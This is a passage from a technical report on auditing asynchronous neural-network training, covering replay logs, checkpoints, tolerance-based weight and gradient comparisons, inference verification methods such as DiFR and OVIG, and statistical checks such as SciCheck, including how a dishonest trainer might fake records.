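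The auditor doesn't have to reproduce the original timing. Updates 1, 2 and 4 all start from version 0, so the auditor can compute their gradients together or one at a time. The auditor must, however, keep each old version until no later entry refers to it. If staleness never exceeds eight, the auditor stores at most nine versions, or 36 GB for a model with a billion four-byte weights.

Engineers already use logs like this where timing affects only a few large decisions. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) describes software that tries many training settings at once. It promotes promising settings to longer runs as soon as results come in, so which ones advance depends on timing. The software logs the sequence of promotions, which is enough to repeat them exactly.

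A small log can also support exact replay of a large model's training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built one to replay training without examples that someone had asked to delete. Each entry takes 32 bytes and covers one microbatch, the portion of a batch that the chip processes at once. Each entry holds a tag for the examples, a random seed, the learning rate, the step number, the microbatch's length, a marker for the end of a step and a checksum. A separate file lists the examples in order. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, a replay with nothing deleted matched the original weights and optimizer state bit for bit.

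That run used one chip and had no asynchronous updates. An asynchronous log would also need to record the worker, the model version it read and the place of its update in the write order, but it could drop other fields, such as a learning rate that follows a known schedule, so an entry would still take roughly 32 bytes. The trainer has to start logging before the run begins, because nobody can reconstruct the order from the finished model.

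### When workers read a mixture of versions

In a Hogwild! run, one read can mix several versions of the weights, so the log has to cover each weight separately instead of recording a single version number. If staleness is at most eight updates, one byte per weight is enough. Each bit shows whether the worker's read included one of the eight most recent updates.

The following sizes are a rough calculation, not measurements from a real system:

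| What the trainer logs | Per update | For a million updates |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, when every read is a complete version | 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| One entry and a byte for each of 20 weights (a sparse model) | 52 bytes | 52 MB |
| A byte for each of a billion weights (a dense model) | 1 GB | 1 PB |
| The worker's whole copy of a billion weights | 4 GB | 4 PB |

A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, is the size of 250,000 saved copies of the same model's weights. Compression could shrink the log considerably if workers mostly read and write the weights in the same sequence, since neighbouring weights would then have the same byte. But the bytes don't show the order in which several updates reached one weight. The log would also need to include that order, which affects rounding unless the workers add in integers.

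Finding out which updates each read included may be harder than storing that information. A worker would need a marker beside each weight, and every write to the weight would have to change its marker. Reading and writing the markers would slow training, and lock-free updates are meant to avoid that kind of overhead. For dense lock-free training, preventing mixed reads looks more practical than logging them.

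General tools for replaying parallel programs don't remove this difficulty. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of reproducible computing, describes several. One, PRES, saves only a partial record of the execution and then tries different replays. It reproduced most of the bugs in its tests within ten attempts. Reproducing the bug is enough for debugging, but an auditor who compares hashes needs every read to match. Another tool, Respec, runs the replay alongside the original program and checks at intervals that the two agree. An auditor who did this for a training run would need enough chips to repeat the whole run.

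### Logging messages between machines

When workers are on separate machines, they exchange updates as messages, which a trainer can log instead of individual memory reads. *SWIFT* (2023) does this to recover from machine failures. It saves the data that machines send to one another, with timestamps, but skips traffic between chips in the same machine. If a machine fails, its replacement loads the latest checkpoint and replays the messages in their original order. The logging runs in the background to slow training less.

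Message logs would let an auditor replay one machine's work without replaying the whole cluster's. The auditor would feed in the messages that the machine received and check that the replay produces the messages it originally sent. Comparing hashes of sent and received messages would then show whether the machines' records agree. But the logs contain full messages rather than references to them, so they take up much more than 32 bytes per update. SWIFT deletes its logs after each new checkpoint. A trainer facing an audit would have to keep them until the auditor had chosen which segments to replay.

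Another option is to control the order in which messages arrive. Gonzalez, Bailis and colleagues (2015) added asynchronous training to Spark, a system for processing data on many machines, in *Asynchronous Complex Analytics in a Distributed Dataflow Architecture*. Their workers broadcast gradients to one another, so results depend on when the messages arrive. They note that a protocol that delivers messages to every worker in the same order could make the system deterministic. A replay would also need a record of how many steps each worker had taken when each message arrived. They did not add such a protocol, because training still converges when a restarted worker catches up approximately from the others' messages. However, an auditor who compares hashes needs the exact state.

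A log can also contain so much that replaying it proves less. *ZOCheck* (2026) provides recovery for a kind of fine-tuning that estimates the slope of the loss by shifting the weights slightly in a random direction, forwards and then backwards, and comparing the two losses. An ordinary processor keeps a second copy of the model up to date by replaying logged updates. It repeats even the shifts that should cancel out, because rounding stops them from cancelling exactly. It never recalculates the losses, so it can often replay faster than the main chip trains. This works well for recovery, but an auditor who did the same would confirm only that the weights follow from the logged updates, not that the updates came from the declared data. For an audit, the log should therefore identify the inputs to each update and leave the auditor to compute the result.

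### What a complete checkpoint must hold

Replay from a log also requires a complete starting state, which most training software doesn't save. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning*, found that the standard checkpointing functions did not allow faithful replay. Their tool, DETrain, also saves the states of the random number generators and the numbers of completed epochs and steps. It doesn't save the shuffled dataset, which it can restore by repeating only the shuffles.

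They also found that timing can affect a run through its random numbers. When parallel threads share one generator, the number each thread gets depends on the order of their requests. In the worst case, two runs with the same seed produced image classifiers that were 28% and 48% accurate on deliberately altered images. DETrain gives each training example its own generator, so the order of requests no longer affects the numbers. With this and other deterministic settings, training repeated exactly for all 29 models they tested, both from the beginning and from four checkpoints each. Training took about 15% longer on average in PyTorch and 46% longer in TensorFlow, another common software package, partly because deterministic operations can be slower.

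A checkpoint in the middle of an asynchronous run needs further information:

- the version of the weights that each worker is using, which may be older than the shared one
- each worker's current batch, its position in the data and the state of its random number generator
- any gradients that workers have finished but not yet applied, and any messages still in transit
- the number of the last update in the write order.

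The trainer doesn't have to save a half-finished gradient, because the auditor can recompute it from the worker's copy of the weights and its batch. Most of the storage goes to these copies, which could take up to 256 GB with 64 workers and a billion four-byte weights, compared with 12 GB for the shared weights and Adam's two averages.

Pausing the run until all workers have applied their updates avoids most of this. When a gradient takes about a second and the trainer saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, the pause wastes less than 0.2% of the run's time. It wastes more if some workers are much slower than others.

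### Imposing a fixed schedule

A trainer who fixes the schedule in advance has little to log. In *Parallel Online Learning*, Hsu, Karampatziakis and colleagues (2011) fixed the schedule for Vowpal Wabbit, a program that trains simple models on very large datasets. Letting threads update the weights without locks had been faster, but the model learned less well and the results were nondeterministic, which they considered unacceptable.

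Hsu and colleagues' version for several machines splits each example's features among them. Each machine sends a partial prediction to a master, which combines them and returns a final prediction that the machine uses to update its weights. Network speed would normally determine how many new examples a machine processes before the reply arrives, but Hsu and colleagues fixed this delay at 1,024 examples. A machine that reaches the limit waits for the master's reply, and a machine that gets a reply early waits for more examples before using it. They report that the fixed delay also helped them develop and debug the program.

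The drawbacks are waiting time and a delay that stays long even when the network is fast. In the worst case, where similar examples arrive together, the bound on the total extra loss grows with the square root of the delay, so a delay of 1,024 makes the bound 32 times as large as a delay of one. If the examples are independent, the delay is harmful mostly early in training and matters little later. A short delay is therefore much safer, as in the pipelines whose updates arrive exactly one step late.

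Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *CLEANBA*, applied a fixed delay to reinforcement learning on video games. They first showed that timing can matter in IMPALA, a system in which many actors play while a learner updates the policy, the model that chooses their moves. An actor may receive a new policy partway through a recorded stretch of play. They ran two IMPALA experiments with identical settings and ten random seeds, but in one they paused the learner for one second after each update.

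During a stretch of 240 moves, the policy changed 12 or 13 times on average without the pause and about once with it, and the learning curves were noticeably different. Huang and colleagues had chosen small batches and long stretches to magnify the effect, and showed the result for only one game. The experiment is good evidence that declared settings may not determine a run's outcome, but it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

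Cleanba makes the actors and the learner wait for each other. The actors play one batch with policy 1, then a second batch with the same policy while the learner uses the first batch to produce policy 2. From then on, the learner always trains on games played by the policy before the current one. A pause in the learner may make the actors wait, but it doesn't change which policy plays each game, so an auditor doesn't need a timing log to know which policy produced which data.

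A system can be fast despite this waiting. With one GPU, Cleanba's version of IMPALA trained 6.8 times as fast as one existing version and 1.2 times as fast as another. With eight GPUs, it was about five times as fast as the first and twice as fast as the second. Much of the gain came from other differences, such as running the actors' policies on GPUs, so these figures do not measure how much the fixed schedule slows training.

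Waiting would probably cost more for language models, because a fixed schedule would make the learner wait for the longest answers.

The order of the data is easier to fix than the timing of updates. Donaghy and colleagues derive the order of the documents from random number generators whose seeds depend only on constants of the run, so an auditor can regenerate the order without a log. An asynchronous trainer could similarly number the batches in advance and give the next one to whichever worker is free, but it would still have to log when each update took effect.

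### Preventing mixed reads

*Consistent Lock-free Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Fast and Stable Convergence* describes Leashed-SGD, which prevents mixed reads and lost updates without locks. Each worker computes its gradient from a complete, fixed version of the weights. It then copies the newest version, applies its update to the copy and tries to publish the result by switching a shared pointer to it. The switch succeeds only if no other worker has published since the copy was made. If it fails, the worker copies the newer version, applies the same gradient and tries again. The trainer can limit the number of retries, and a worker that reaches the limit discards its gradient.

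Published versions have consecutive numbers, so every update has a definite place in the order. Workers still finish in an unpredictable order, but the trainer can now log the run with one short entry per update. Replay doesn't need the discarded gradients, since they don't affect the weights, but a log for checking reported compute should include them because producing them uses compute.

For small networks, this design was faster than Hogwild!. With 16 threads training a network of 134,794 weights to recognise handwritten digits, the best version of Leashed-SGD typically took 65 seconds to reduce the loss to 2.5% of its starting value, while Hogwild! and a version with locks took 80 to 89 seconds. With 68 threads, Leashed-SGD still converged, but neither Hogwild! nor the version with locks halved the loss in any run.

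Those results may not carry over to large models, because a worker has to copy all the weights for each attempt to publish. For a billion weights of four bytes, that is 4 GB each time. The analysis of Leashed-SGD predicts the share of workers that are busy publishing:

$$\frac{T_u}{T_u + T_c}$$

where $T_u$ is the time an update takes and $T_c$ is the time a gradient takes. If an update takes a ninth as long as a gradient, 10% of the workers are publishing at any moment. If the two take equally long, half of them are, and many attempts will fail because another worker published first. The design also needs memory for up to three copies of the weights per worker.

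### Separating updates that conflict

Two updates conflict if they use any of the same weights. Updates that don't conflict give bit-identical results in either order. *CYCLADES* (Pan, Lam and colleagues, 2016) uses this to run many updates in parallel and still get the same result as a single worker processing them one after another.

CYCLADES draws a set of updates, numbers them and sorts them into groups so that updates in different groups never share a weight. One core then processes each group in numerical order. Suppose Ann and Bob rate the same film, Cal rates a second film and Dee rates a third. Ann's and Bob's ratings both change the weights for their film, so one core processes Ann's and then Bob's. Two other cores can process Cal's and Dee's at any time. When all the cores have finished, they start on the next set.

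The set has to be small enough to fall apart into many groups. If there are n possible updates and none conflicts with more than Δ others, Pan and colleagues draw

$$B = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n}{\Delta}$$

updates at a time, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. They prove that the largest group is then very likely to contain at most on the order of log(n)/ε² updates, so no core gets a very large share of the work. (Here Δ counts conflicts, unlike the Δ in the Hogwild! analysis.)

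This formula also explains why sparse problems are easier. In the Netflix data, no rating shares weights with more than 0.3% of the others, so n/Δ is above 330. With ε = 0.1, CYCLADES could draw about 300 ratings at a time. In a dense network, every update conflicts with every other, so n/Δ is about 1. Each set would contain a single update, and nothing could run in parallel.

On sufficiently sparse problems, CYCLADES was up to 40% faster than Hogwild!, even though it has to sort the updates first and the cores wait for one another after each set. This is partly because each core repeatedly uses the same weights, which are already in its fast local memory. For algorithms that reduce gradient noise, CYCLADES was up to five times as fast as the asynchronous versions of those algorithms.

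This result is the most convenient for an auditor because the trainer needs to record only how it drew the updates, and the auditor can then replay them on a single core. A trainer of a sparse model would also find it hard to argue that it needs lock-free writes for speed.

### Replaying asynchronous reinforcement learning

In asynchronous reinforcement learning for language models, timing affects which model-generated answers the learner trains on, but only the learner changes the weights. An auditor can therefore treat those answers as recorded data and replay the learner step by step.

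For each batch, the trainer has to log the answers in order and their scores, along with the model version that generated each token and the probability that version gave it. At 12 bytes per token, ten billion generated tokens would take 120 GB. That is about three times the size of the text, but far less than a set of full checkpoints for a large model. If the learner's arithmetic is deterministic, the replay can be bit-exact even if the answers arrived at irregular times.

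Rerunning the updates shows that the new weights follow from the logged answers and scores, but not that the model wrote those answers. A trainer could insert text from another model, or text designed to teach a forbidden skill, and log it as the model's own. The auditor therefore has to check a sample of the answers separately and rerun the grader on them.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, offer a check that tolerates small numerical differences. To choose a token, the model gives every candidate a score, and the software adds random noise and picks the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. More than 98% of the tokens matched in honest tests. Where they differ, the auditor measures how far the reported token's total falls below the highest one:

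$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $t^*$ is the reported token, $\hat t$ is the auditor's choice, ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A single mismatch means little, so the auditor averages δ over many tokens. The check is faster than generating the answer again because the auditor can process all the answer's tokens in parallel.

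In tests on trained models, this method needed at most 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed the weights to four bits each. Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the auditor had to allow for different types of chip, the basic method could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models.

Neighbouring versions of a model in training could be even harder to tell apart, and Karvonen and colleagues did not test this. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary numerical differences can be nearly as large as the effect of one training step. A check that tolerates such differences might accept an answer from version 7 as coming from version 8. It would be more useful for detecting text from a completely different model.

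An exact check avoids this problem. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the trainer has to record the exact weights, details of the hardware and software, and the number of sequences that the chips processed together at each step. This number changes during generation, but recording it takes only one integer per step. If the software processes prompts and generates answers in the same step, the trainer also has to log the length of each sequence.

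The trainer can save a hash of the model's internal values at the end of a long answer, and the auditor can recompute it. Because those values depend on all the earlier calculations, a different version of the weights would almost certainly give a different hash. The check works only if the software avoids operations whose order depends on timing. If 0.1% of the answers had false records, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

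A matching hash doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can write anything, run the correct model over it and save valid internal values. The auditor must therefore also use the seed to check how the tokens were chosen. A fixed rule should derive the seed from, for example, the prompt number and attempt number, so that the trainer can't pick it afterwards.

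The trainer could also generate many answers honestly and log only those that push the model in a preferred direction. Every logged answer would pass both checks. An auditor can detect this only if the log also includes the discarded answers and the reason for discarding them. Some asynchronous systems routinely drop answers that have waited too long, so a missing answer alone is not a sign of cheating.

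### Whether the log is true

A successful replay shows that the recorded result follows from the log, but not that the log describes what happened. Abdullah X similarly argues that, when checking deletion, matching weights show that a model equals the result of a declared computation but cannot show whether a particular example was ever used to train it.

In the earlier example, a skipped update and a lost one both left the weight at 0.90. A trainer who skipped the update could log it as lost, and the auditor's replay would then match instead of showing an unexplained mismatch. That match would not make the trainer's claim any more trustworthy.

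Strict rules on what a log may contain, such as a ban on lost updates and a limit on staleness, would still leave a trainer many logs to choose from. If each of 1,000 updates could have any staleness from zero to eight, there would be about 10^954 possible logs. Many would lead to different weights, and a dishonest trainer could search for one that produces a model it prefers. All the logs would use the declared batches, which limits what the trainer could achieve, but the resulting weights could differ far more than they would from rounding.

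Committing the entries during the run makes such a search harder. Each worker would log its batch and the weight version when it reads the weights, then log its update's place in the write order when it applies the update. The trainer would include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, as Xia and colleagues do for synchronous steps, and publish the latest hash every minute or so. Each update would need two 32-byte entries, plus a 32-byte hash for each, so a million updates would take 128 MB.

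Publishing the order of updates every minute would prevent the trainer from finishing the run, seeing how the model turned out and then writing a more convenient history. It would also prevent the trainer from changing an entry after learning which segments the auditor will replay. The trainer could still try several orders within each minute and publish the best one, but a different order usually produces different weights, so the trainer would have to compute new gradients. Publishing more often would leave less time for this.

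Early commitment cannot stop a trainer from writing a false entry. To catch false entries, the auditor needs evidence that the trainer doesn't control, such as an independent record of network traffic. This record could confirm when machines exchanged updates, but it would not capture the reads and writes of a Hogwild! run inside one computer, because they don't cross the network. A trainer could also slow down chosen workers to produce a preferred order, which the log would then record accurately.

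## Comparing weights or gradients within a tolerance

Many trainers will have no log of the order of updates, or only one that the auditor has no reason to trust. The auditor can still replay a segment and accept it if the result is within a set tolerance of the recorded checkpoint. For this, the trainer only has to keep checkpoints, batches and settings. The tolerance is difficult to choose, and lock-free updates make the choice much harder than rounding does.

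### Setting the tolerance

If the replay of a segment ends at weights W′ and the trainer recorded W, the segment passes if

$$d(W', W) \le \delta$$

where d is a distance, usually the square root of the summed squared differences over all the weights, and δ is the tolerance. If δ is too small, the auditor rejects honest runs. If it is too large, the auditor accepts false ones.

To choose δ, someone trains honestly, replays segments of that run on the kinds of machine an auditor might use, and measures how far apart the results are. Jia and colleagues require

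$$\text{largest honest replay error} < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

where $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between two models trained independently. This leaves a lot of room: for single steps of ResNet-20, δ could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The upper limit is also too generous for an auditor who suspects the trainer. Someone who misreports a few steps of a real run still ends up nowhere near as far away as an unrelated model would be. Jia and colleagues suggest a tighter rule of thumb, which is to set δ to the average size of a few gradient updates. Even then, a segment with one skipped update would be close to passing.

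A tolerance measured in one setting may be wrong in another, because honest error depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the segment length and the training settings. When Jia and colleagues replayed 12-step segments, the learning rate had little effect on the error until it reached 1, where the error rose sharply. *SciCheck* sets its tolerance at ten times the largest honest error, and for one image model that tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights had moved. It still rejected some honest runs. *TAO* (2025) calibrates tolerances for single operations in a neural network and also uses theoretical error bounds, which apply to any hardware. The calibrated tolerances are tighter but specific to the model.

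Researchers have since shown that early distance-based tests, including Proof-of-Learning, can accept false records, as Srivastava and colleagues note.

The earlier example with two workers and one weight shows how the two errors trade off. The weight starts at 1, and an auditor who replays the two updates one after the other gets 0.81.

| What the trainer did | Recorded weight | Distance from the replay |
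|---|---|---|
| One update after the other | 0.81 | 0 |
| Both workers read first, and both writes counted | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Both workers read first, and one write erased the other | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Skipped one update | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Skipped both updates | 1.00 | 0.19 |

If the trainer used atomic additions, a tolerance of 0.02 separates the honest runs from the false ones. If writes can erase one another, the auditor needs a tolerance of at least 0.09 to accept every honest run, but at that tolerance also accepts a trainer who did only half the work.

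### How far off a stale gradient can be

The size of the staleness error follows from two standard assumptions. The first is that no gradient has a norm above G. The second is that the loss is smooth with constant L, so moving the weights by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) defines both. Here they must hold for the loss on each batch.

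Suppose a gradient has a staleness of t. With learning rate h, each of the t intervening updates moves the weights by at most hG, so together they move them by at most thG. The worker's gradient therefore differs from a fresh one by at most

$$L \times t h G = hLtG$$

With h = 0.01, L = 1 and t = 8, the difference is up to 0.08G, or 8% of the largest possible gradient. A single rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes a number by at most about 0.000006%, less than a millionth as much. Even in FP16, one rounding changes a number of ordinary size by at most about 0.05%.

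In the log of four updates in the previous section, worker C used a gradient of 1.00 with a staleness of three, when a fresh gradient would have been 0.71. The difference of 0.29 is close to the formula's limit of 0.1 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 0.30 because all the updates pushed the weight in the same direction. If the eight updates in the larger example were at right angles to one another, they would move the weights by only √8 times the length of one step, and the gradient could be off by about 2.8% of G.

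The trainer multiplies a stale gradient by the learning rate before applying it to the weights. In the example with t = 8, one stale update therefore causes an error in the weights of up to 0.01 × 0.08G = 0.0008G. A lost update omits a whole step of up to 0.01G, which is 12.5 times as large.

The same reasoning covers inconsistent reads, because a worker that has read only parts of the last t updates is no further from the current weights than one that has read none of them. *Elastic Consistency* (2020) turns this distance into a general condition for asynchronous training to converge. The gap between the weights a worker reads and the true weights must stay below a limit that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. A run can meet this condition and still vary far too much for a tight tolerance.

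Real delays can be much longer than eight updates. *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) cites measurements from a run with 40 workers, where the average staleness was 40 and the maximum was 1,200. With the same h and L, the formula gives 40% of G for the average and 1,200% for the maximum. Two gradients of length G can never differ by more than 2G, so the auditor learns nothing from the formula at the maximum staleness. The same is true at a staleness of eight if L is 25 or more.

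Mishchenko and colleagues proved that asynchronous SGD can converge at a rate that depends on the number of workers and not on the delays, if the trainer lowers the learning rate for late gradients roughly in proportion to their staleness. Their proof assumes that each update takes effect as a whole, so it doesn't cover Hogwild!-style writes. Lowering the learning rate this way also makes an audit without a log harder. If the trainer applied an update eight steps late at an eighth of the full learning rate, an auditor who didn't know about the delay would replay it at the full rate and be off by seven-eighths of a full-rate step.

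### Longer segments and larger differences

Once the replay and the original run have different weights, their later gradients differ too, even on the same batch. Suppose that no update is lost and that the auditor knows the order in which updates took effect, but not which weights each worker had read. If $D_k$ is the distance between the two runs after k updates, then

$$D_{k+1} \le (1 + hL)\,D_k + h^2LtG$$

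The last term is the new staleness error, and the factor 1 + hL allows for the growth of the old one. Starting from the same checkpoint, this gives

$$D_k \le thG\,\big((1+hL)^k - 1\big)$$

For h = 0.01, L = 1 and t = 8, the results are:

| Updates in the segment | Largest difference from staleness | Furthest the weights can move | Difference as a share of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008G | 0.01G | 8% |
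| 10 | 0.0084G | 0.1G | 8.4% |
| 100 | 0.14G | 1G | 14% |
| 390 | 3.8G | 3.9G | 97% |

At 390 updates, the length of one epoch in the ResNet-20 tests, almost any result would fall within a tolerance set from this bound, so an auditor could not use it.

The bound is for the worst case at every step, and real runs diverge more slowly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks, slightly changing the weights of one and removing all other randomness. The distance between the two grew during training, but not exponentially. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to send a ResNet-20 to a different loss basin. The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large changes made a difference.

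A lock-free run adds a new disturbance at almost every update, so these experiments don't show how far it would drift. They do suggest that one tolerance for a whole run is a poor choice, because a tolerance wide enough for the first few hundred steps may be needlessly loose for the rest. An auditor also can't assume that a model far into training is always stable, because Kwok and colleagues found that some language models became more sensitive to small changes in fine-tuning after longer pre-training.

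Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance but need more storage. At 12 GB per checkpoint for a model with a billion weights, a run of a million updates needs 12 TB of checkpoints with segments of 1,000 updates, and 1.2 PB with segments of 10 updates. Srivastava and colleagues calculated that comparing weights at every step would take more than 140 times as much storage as their own method, which logs rounding directions, and would still leave some chance of error.

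Asynchronous training also limits how short the segments can be, because the workers have to pause at each checkpoint. With 64 workers and segments of 64 updates, each worker would make about one update between pauses, which is little different from synchronous training. A trainer who wants the speed of asynchronous updates therefore needs segments many times longer than the number of workers, which gives differences between the original run and the re-execution more time to grow.

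### Comparing gradients instead of weights

A single distance also doesn't show where the differences are. If rounding changes each of a million numbers by 0.000001, the overall distance is 0.001. If a trainer also changes one of the numbers by 0.0005, the distance rises by only 12%, but the largest single difference grows about 500-fold.

*OVIG* compares gradients and checks the whole range of differences between them. Each member of an audit committee replays a segment, then computes the gradient on one batch twice, once at the replayed weights and once at the recorded ones. The member then calculates percentiles for the size of the differences between the two gradients, from the 1st through the median to the maximum. Every percentile must be below a limit set in advance, for both the absolute differences and the differences relative to the gradient's size.

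One reason to compare gradients is that they reflect how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. Two sets of weights may be equally far from the replayed weights, but if one differs in a direction where the loss curves more steeply, its gradient will differ more. Another reason is that training software often clips or scales gradients before applying them, which can hide a deviation from a test that compares only weights.

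OVIG sets its limits from a short, honest training run whose steps are replayed on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. It takes the largest difference at each position in the gradient, computes percentiles of these differences and, for real audits, multiplies the percentiles by three. The paper tests the method on fine-tuning four models: a language model with 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. Most of the tests train only a small part of the model.

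With limits taken from the first 100 steps, and before those limits were tripled, the test rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Tripled limits from one GPU caused no rejections on another, but tripled limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a dataset of general instructions. That rate matters because a provider fails the audit if any sampled segment fails. If rejections were independent, an audit of 25 segments would fail an honest provider 24% of the time at a rate of 1.1%, and 2.5% of the time at 0.1%.

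The team then tested a provider who knows the rules and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the test allows. They compared OVIG with a test based on weight distance, calibrated in the same way. The figures are the share of targeted answers that the provider managed to change:

| Steps per segment | Weight distance, Qwen3-4B | Weight distance, image classifier | Weight distance, text classifier | OVIG, all three models |
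|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 100% | 11% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 0% |

This is strong evidence against relying on a single weight distance over long segments. The evidence for OVIG is weaker, since its designers tried only one kind of adaptive manipulation and excluded attacks on the optimizer state. To save time, a committee can also check a random sample of the gradient. Sampling 200,000 of 24.9 million positions cut the percentile calculation from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds, but any given position had a less than 1% chance of being included.

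Long segments keep the added computation and storage low. For a fine-tuning run of a million steps, with 2,000 steps per segment and a five-member committee checking 5% of the segments, OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, excluding the initial calibration. Storage fell from about 100 TB with a checkpoint at every step to about 50 GB. A single false segment has only a 5% chance of being checked, so OVIG relies on a deposit that the provider loses if caught.

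### What an asynchronous trainer would have to declare

OVIG counts a stale update as a violation. Its public task description fixes the update rule, the batch order and the random seeds before training starts, so the committee expects each gradient to come from the current weights. In one test, the provider substituted a gradient from an earlier step, and OVIG caught every case. An honest provider training with Hogwild! would presumably fail the same check, since its gradients can also be stale.

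If the delay is fixed, as in a pipeline whose gradients always arrive one step late, the trainer can include it in the declared update rule, and a gradient of any other age would then be a violation.

A variable delay is harder to declare because nobody knows it before the run. The trainer could instead declare constraints in advance, such as the number of workers, the maximum staleness, and the use of atomic additions and complete reads. If the trainer also committed to a log of the versions that workers read, the tolerance would have to allow only for rounding. This would keep the test tight, but it would bring back the logging that a tolerance was supposed to avoid, and with it the problem of false entries.

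Without a log, the only remaining option is to calibrate the limits on honest asynchronous runs. In the OVIG results for Qwen3-4B, stale updates exceeded the tripled limits by a factor of about 300,000 on average, compared with about 39,000 when a tenth of each batch was left out. Stale updates were also further outside the limits than reduced batches on the other three models. Limits wide enough to pass these stale updates would therefore probably also pass a provider who skipped a tenth of the work. This comparison may overstate the problem for asynchronous training, because the substituted gradient probably came from an earlier batch as well as earlier weights, whereas an asynchronous worker uses the right batch and weights that are only slightly old.

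Calibration also becomes easier to manipulate. An auditor can measure rounding differences by buying and testing the same chips and software, but staleness depends on how busy the cluster is and how fast each worker runs, so the calibration must run on the trainer's cluster or a close copy of it. A trainer could widen the tolerance by slowing some workers during those runs. A declared maximum staleness would limit this if the auditor could check it.

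### More replays or a better threshold

An auditor might hope to overcome honest variation by replaying each segment several times. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tests this idea on a different problem, checking workflows that chain language-model calls, document searches and other tools. Because these workflows give different outputs each time, the checker repeats a stage several times and measures how much each new output differs in meaning from the claimed one. It accepts the claim if the median difference is below a threshold.

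With one fixed threshold for every case, the checker accepted all 15 honest claims but caught only 3 of 29 false claims with one repetition and 2 of 29 with five. More repetitions give a more precise estimate of the distance between a claim and an honest result, but they don't change that distance, so they don't help reject a false claim that lies within the threshold.

The fixed threshold was loose because it had to suit the most variable cases. It was 0.608, when honest repetitions typically differed from the claim by only 0.088. Alimoğlu then calculated a separate threshold for each case from the repetitions themselves:

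$$\text{median distance from the claim} \le \mu + \sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between pairs of repetitions. With five repetitions, this caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and still accepted all 15 honest claims. The best fixed threshold that accepted all the honest claims caught only nine, and Alimoğlu could find it only by looking at the results. With three repetitions, the new rule rejected three of the 15 honest claims, because so few repetitions gave a poor estimate of the normal variation.

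The reasoning about fixed thresholds applies to training, but the numbers do not, because they come from a small test on text. An auditor cannot expose a false result that lies within the tolerance by replaying the same lock-free segment many times or by drawing more segments of the same kind. A tolerance measured separately for each segment could be tighter where timing has little effect.

Such a rule can reject an honest run whose schedule gives an unusual result. In the two-worker example with atomic additions, suppose that five replays give 0.80 four times and 0.81 once. The mean distance between pairs is 0.004 and the standard deviation is about 0.005, so the threshold is about 0.009. The auditor would correctly reject a recorded weight of 0.90, but would also reject an honest 0.81, because its median distance from the replays is 0.01.

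Five replays also take five times the computation of one, and the auditor has to run them under conditions that produce the same kind of variation as the trainer's. An auditor who reran a 64-worker segment on eight workers would see much less staleness than the trainer did and would set the tolerance too low.

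## Statistical checks on the course of training and the finished model

When honest replays disagree, an auditor can check whether the run looks like an honest run of the declared procedure, rather than try to reproduce the trainer's weights. This suits asynchronous training because the auditor doesn't need the schedule of updates. The auditor compares quantities that should vary little between honest runs, such as the loss, the size of the gradients, or how well the model predicts its own training data.

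Statistical checks give weaker evidence than a successful replay because a plausible record may not be the actual one. A record is plausible if an honest run could have produced it, and actual if it describes the run that produced the weights. Suppose a trainer trains one model on permitted data and another on forbidden data, then hands over the first model's loss curve with the second model's weights. The curve is plausible because it comes from an honest run, but it doesn't describe the run that produced those weights.

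### Statistics logged during training

*SciCheck* measures how much an auditor can learn from a log of such statistics. The auditor first trains a reference model under the declared settings. During both this run and the trainer's, software logs 15 or 16 numbers after every batch, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the distance the weights moved. The auditor trains a small neural network on the reference log to recognize normal sequences of these numbers, then uses it to detect anomalies in the trainer's log. Two simpler checks test for weakened gradients and for copied stretches of log. Finally, the auditor replays ten randomly drawn segments of 50 steps each.

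The experiments covered 2,700 training runs of three kinds of network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The networks were a classifier for particle-physics data, a classifier for photos of cats and dogs, and an autoencoder that learned to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. A quarter of the runs were honest. In the others, the trainer flipped the signs of some gradient entries, corrupted some of the training examples, or skipped the end of the run and invented the rest of the log. Each kind of cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, examples or steps.

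The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of cheating runs that the auditor rejected with the share of rejections that were correct. A perfect auditor scores 1, and one who rejects every run scores 0.40.

| | Physics classifier | Photo classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all checks | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Honest runs rejected, all checks | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| F1, logged statistics only | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
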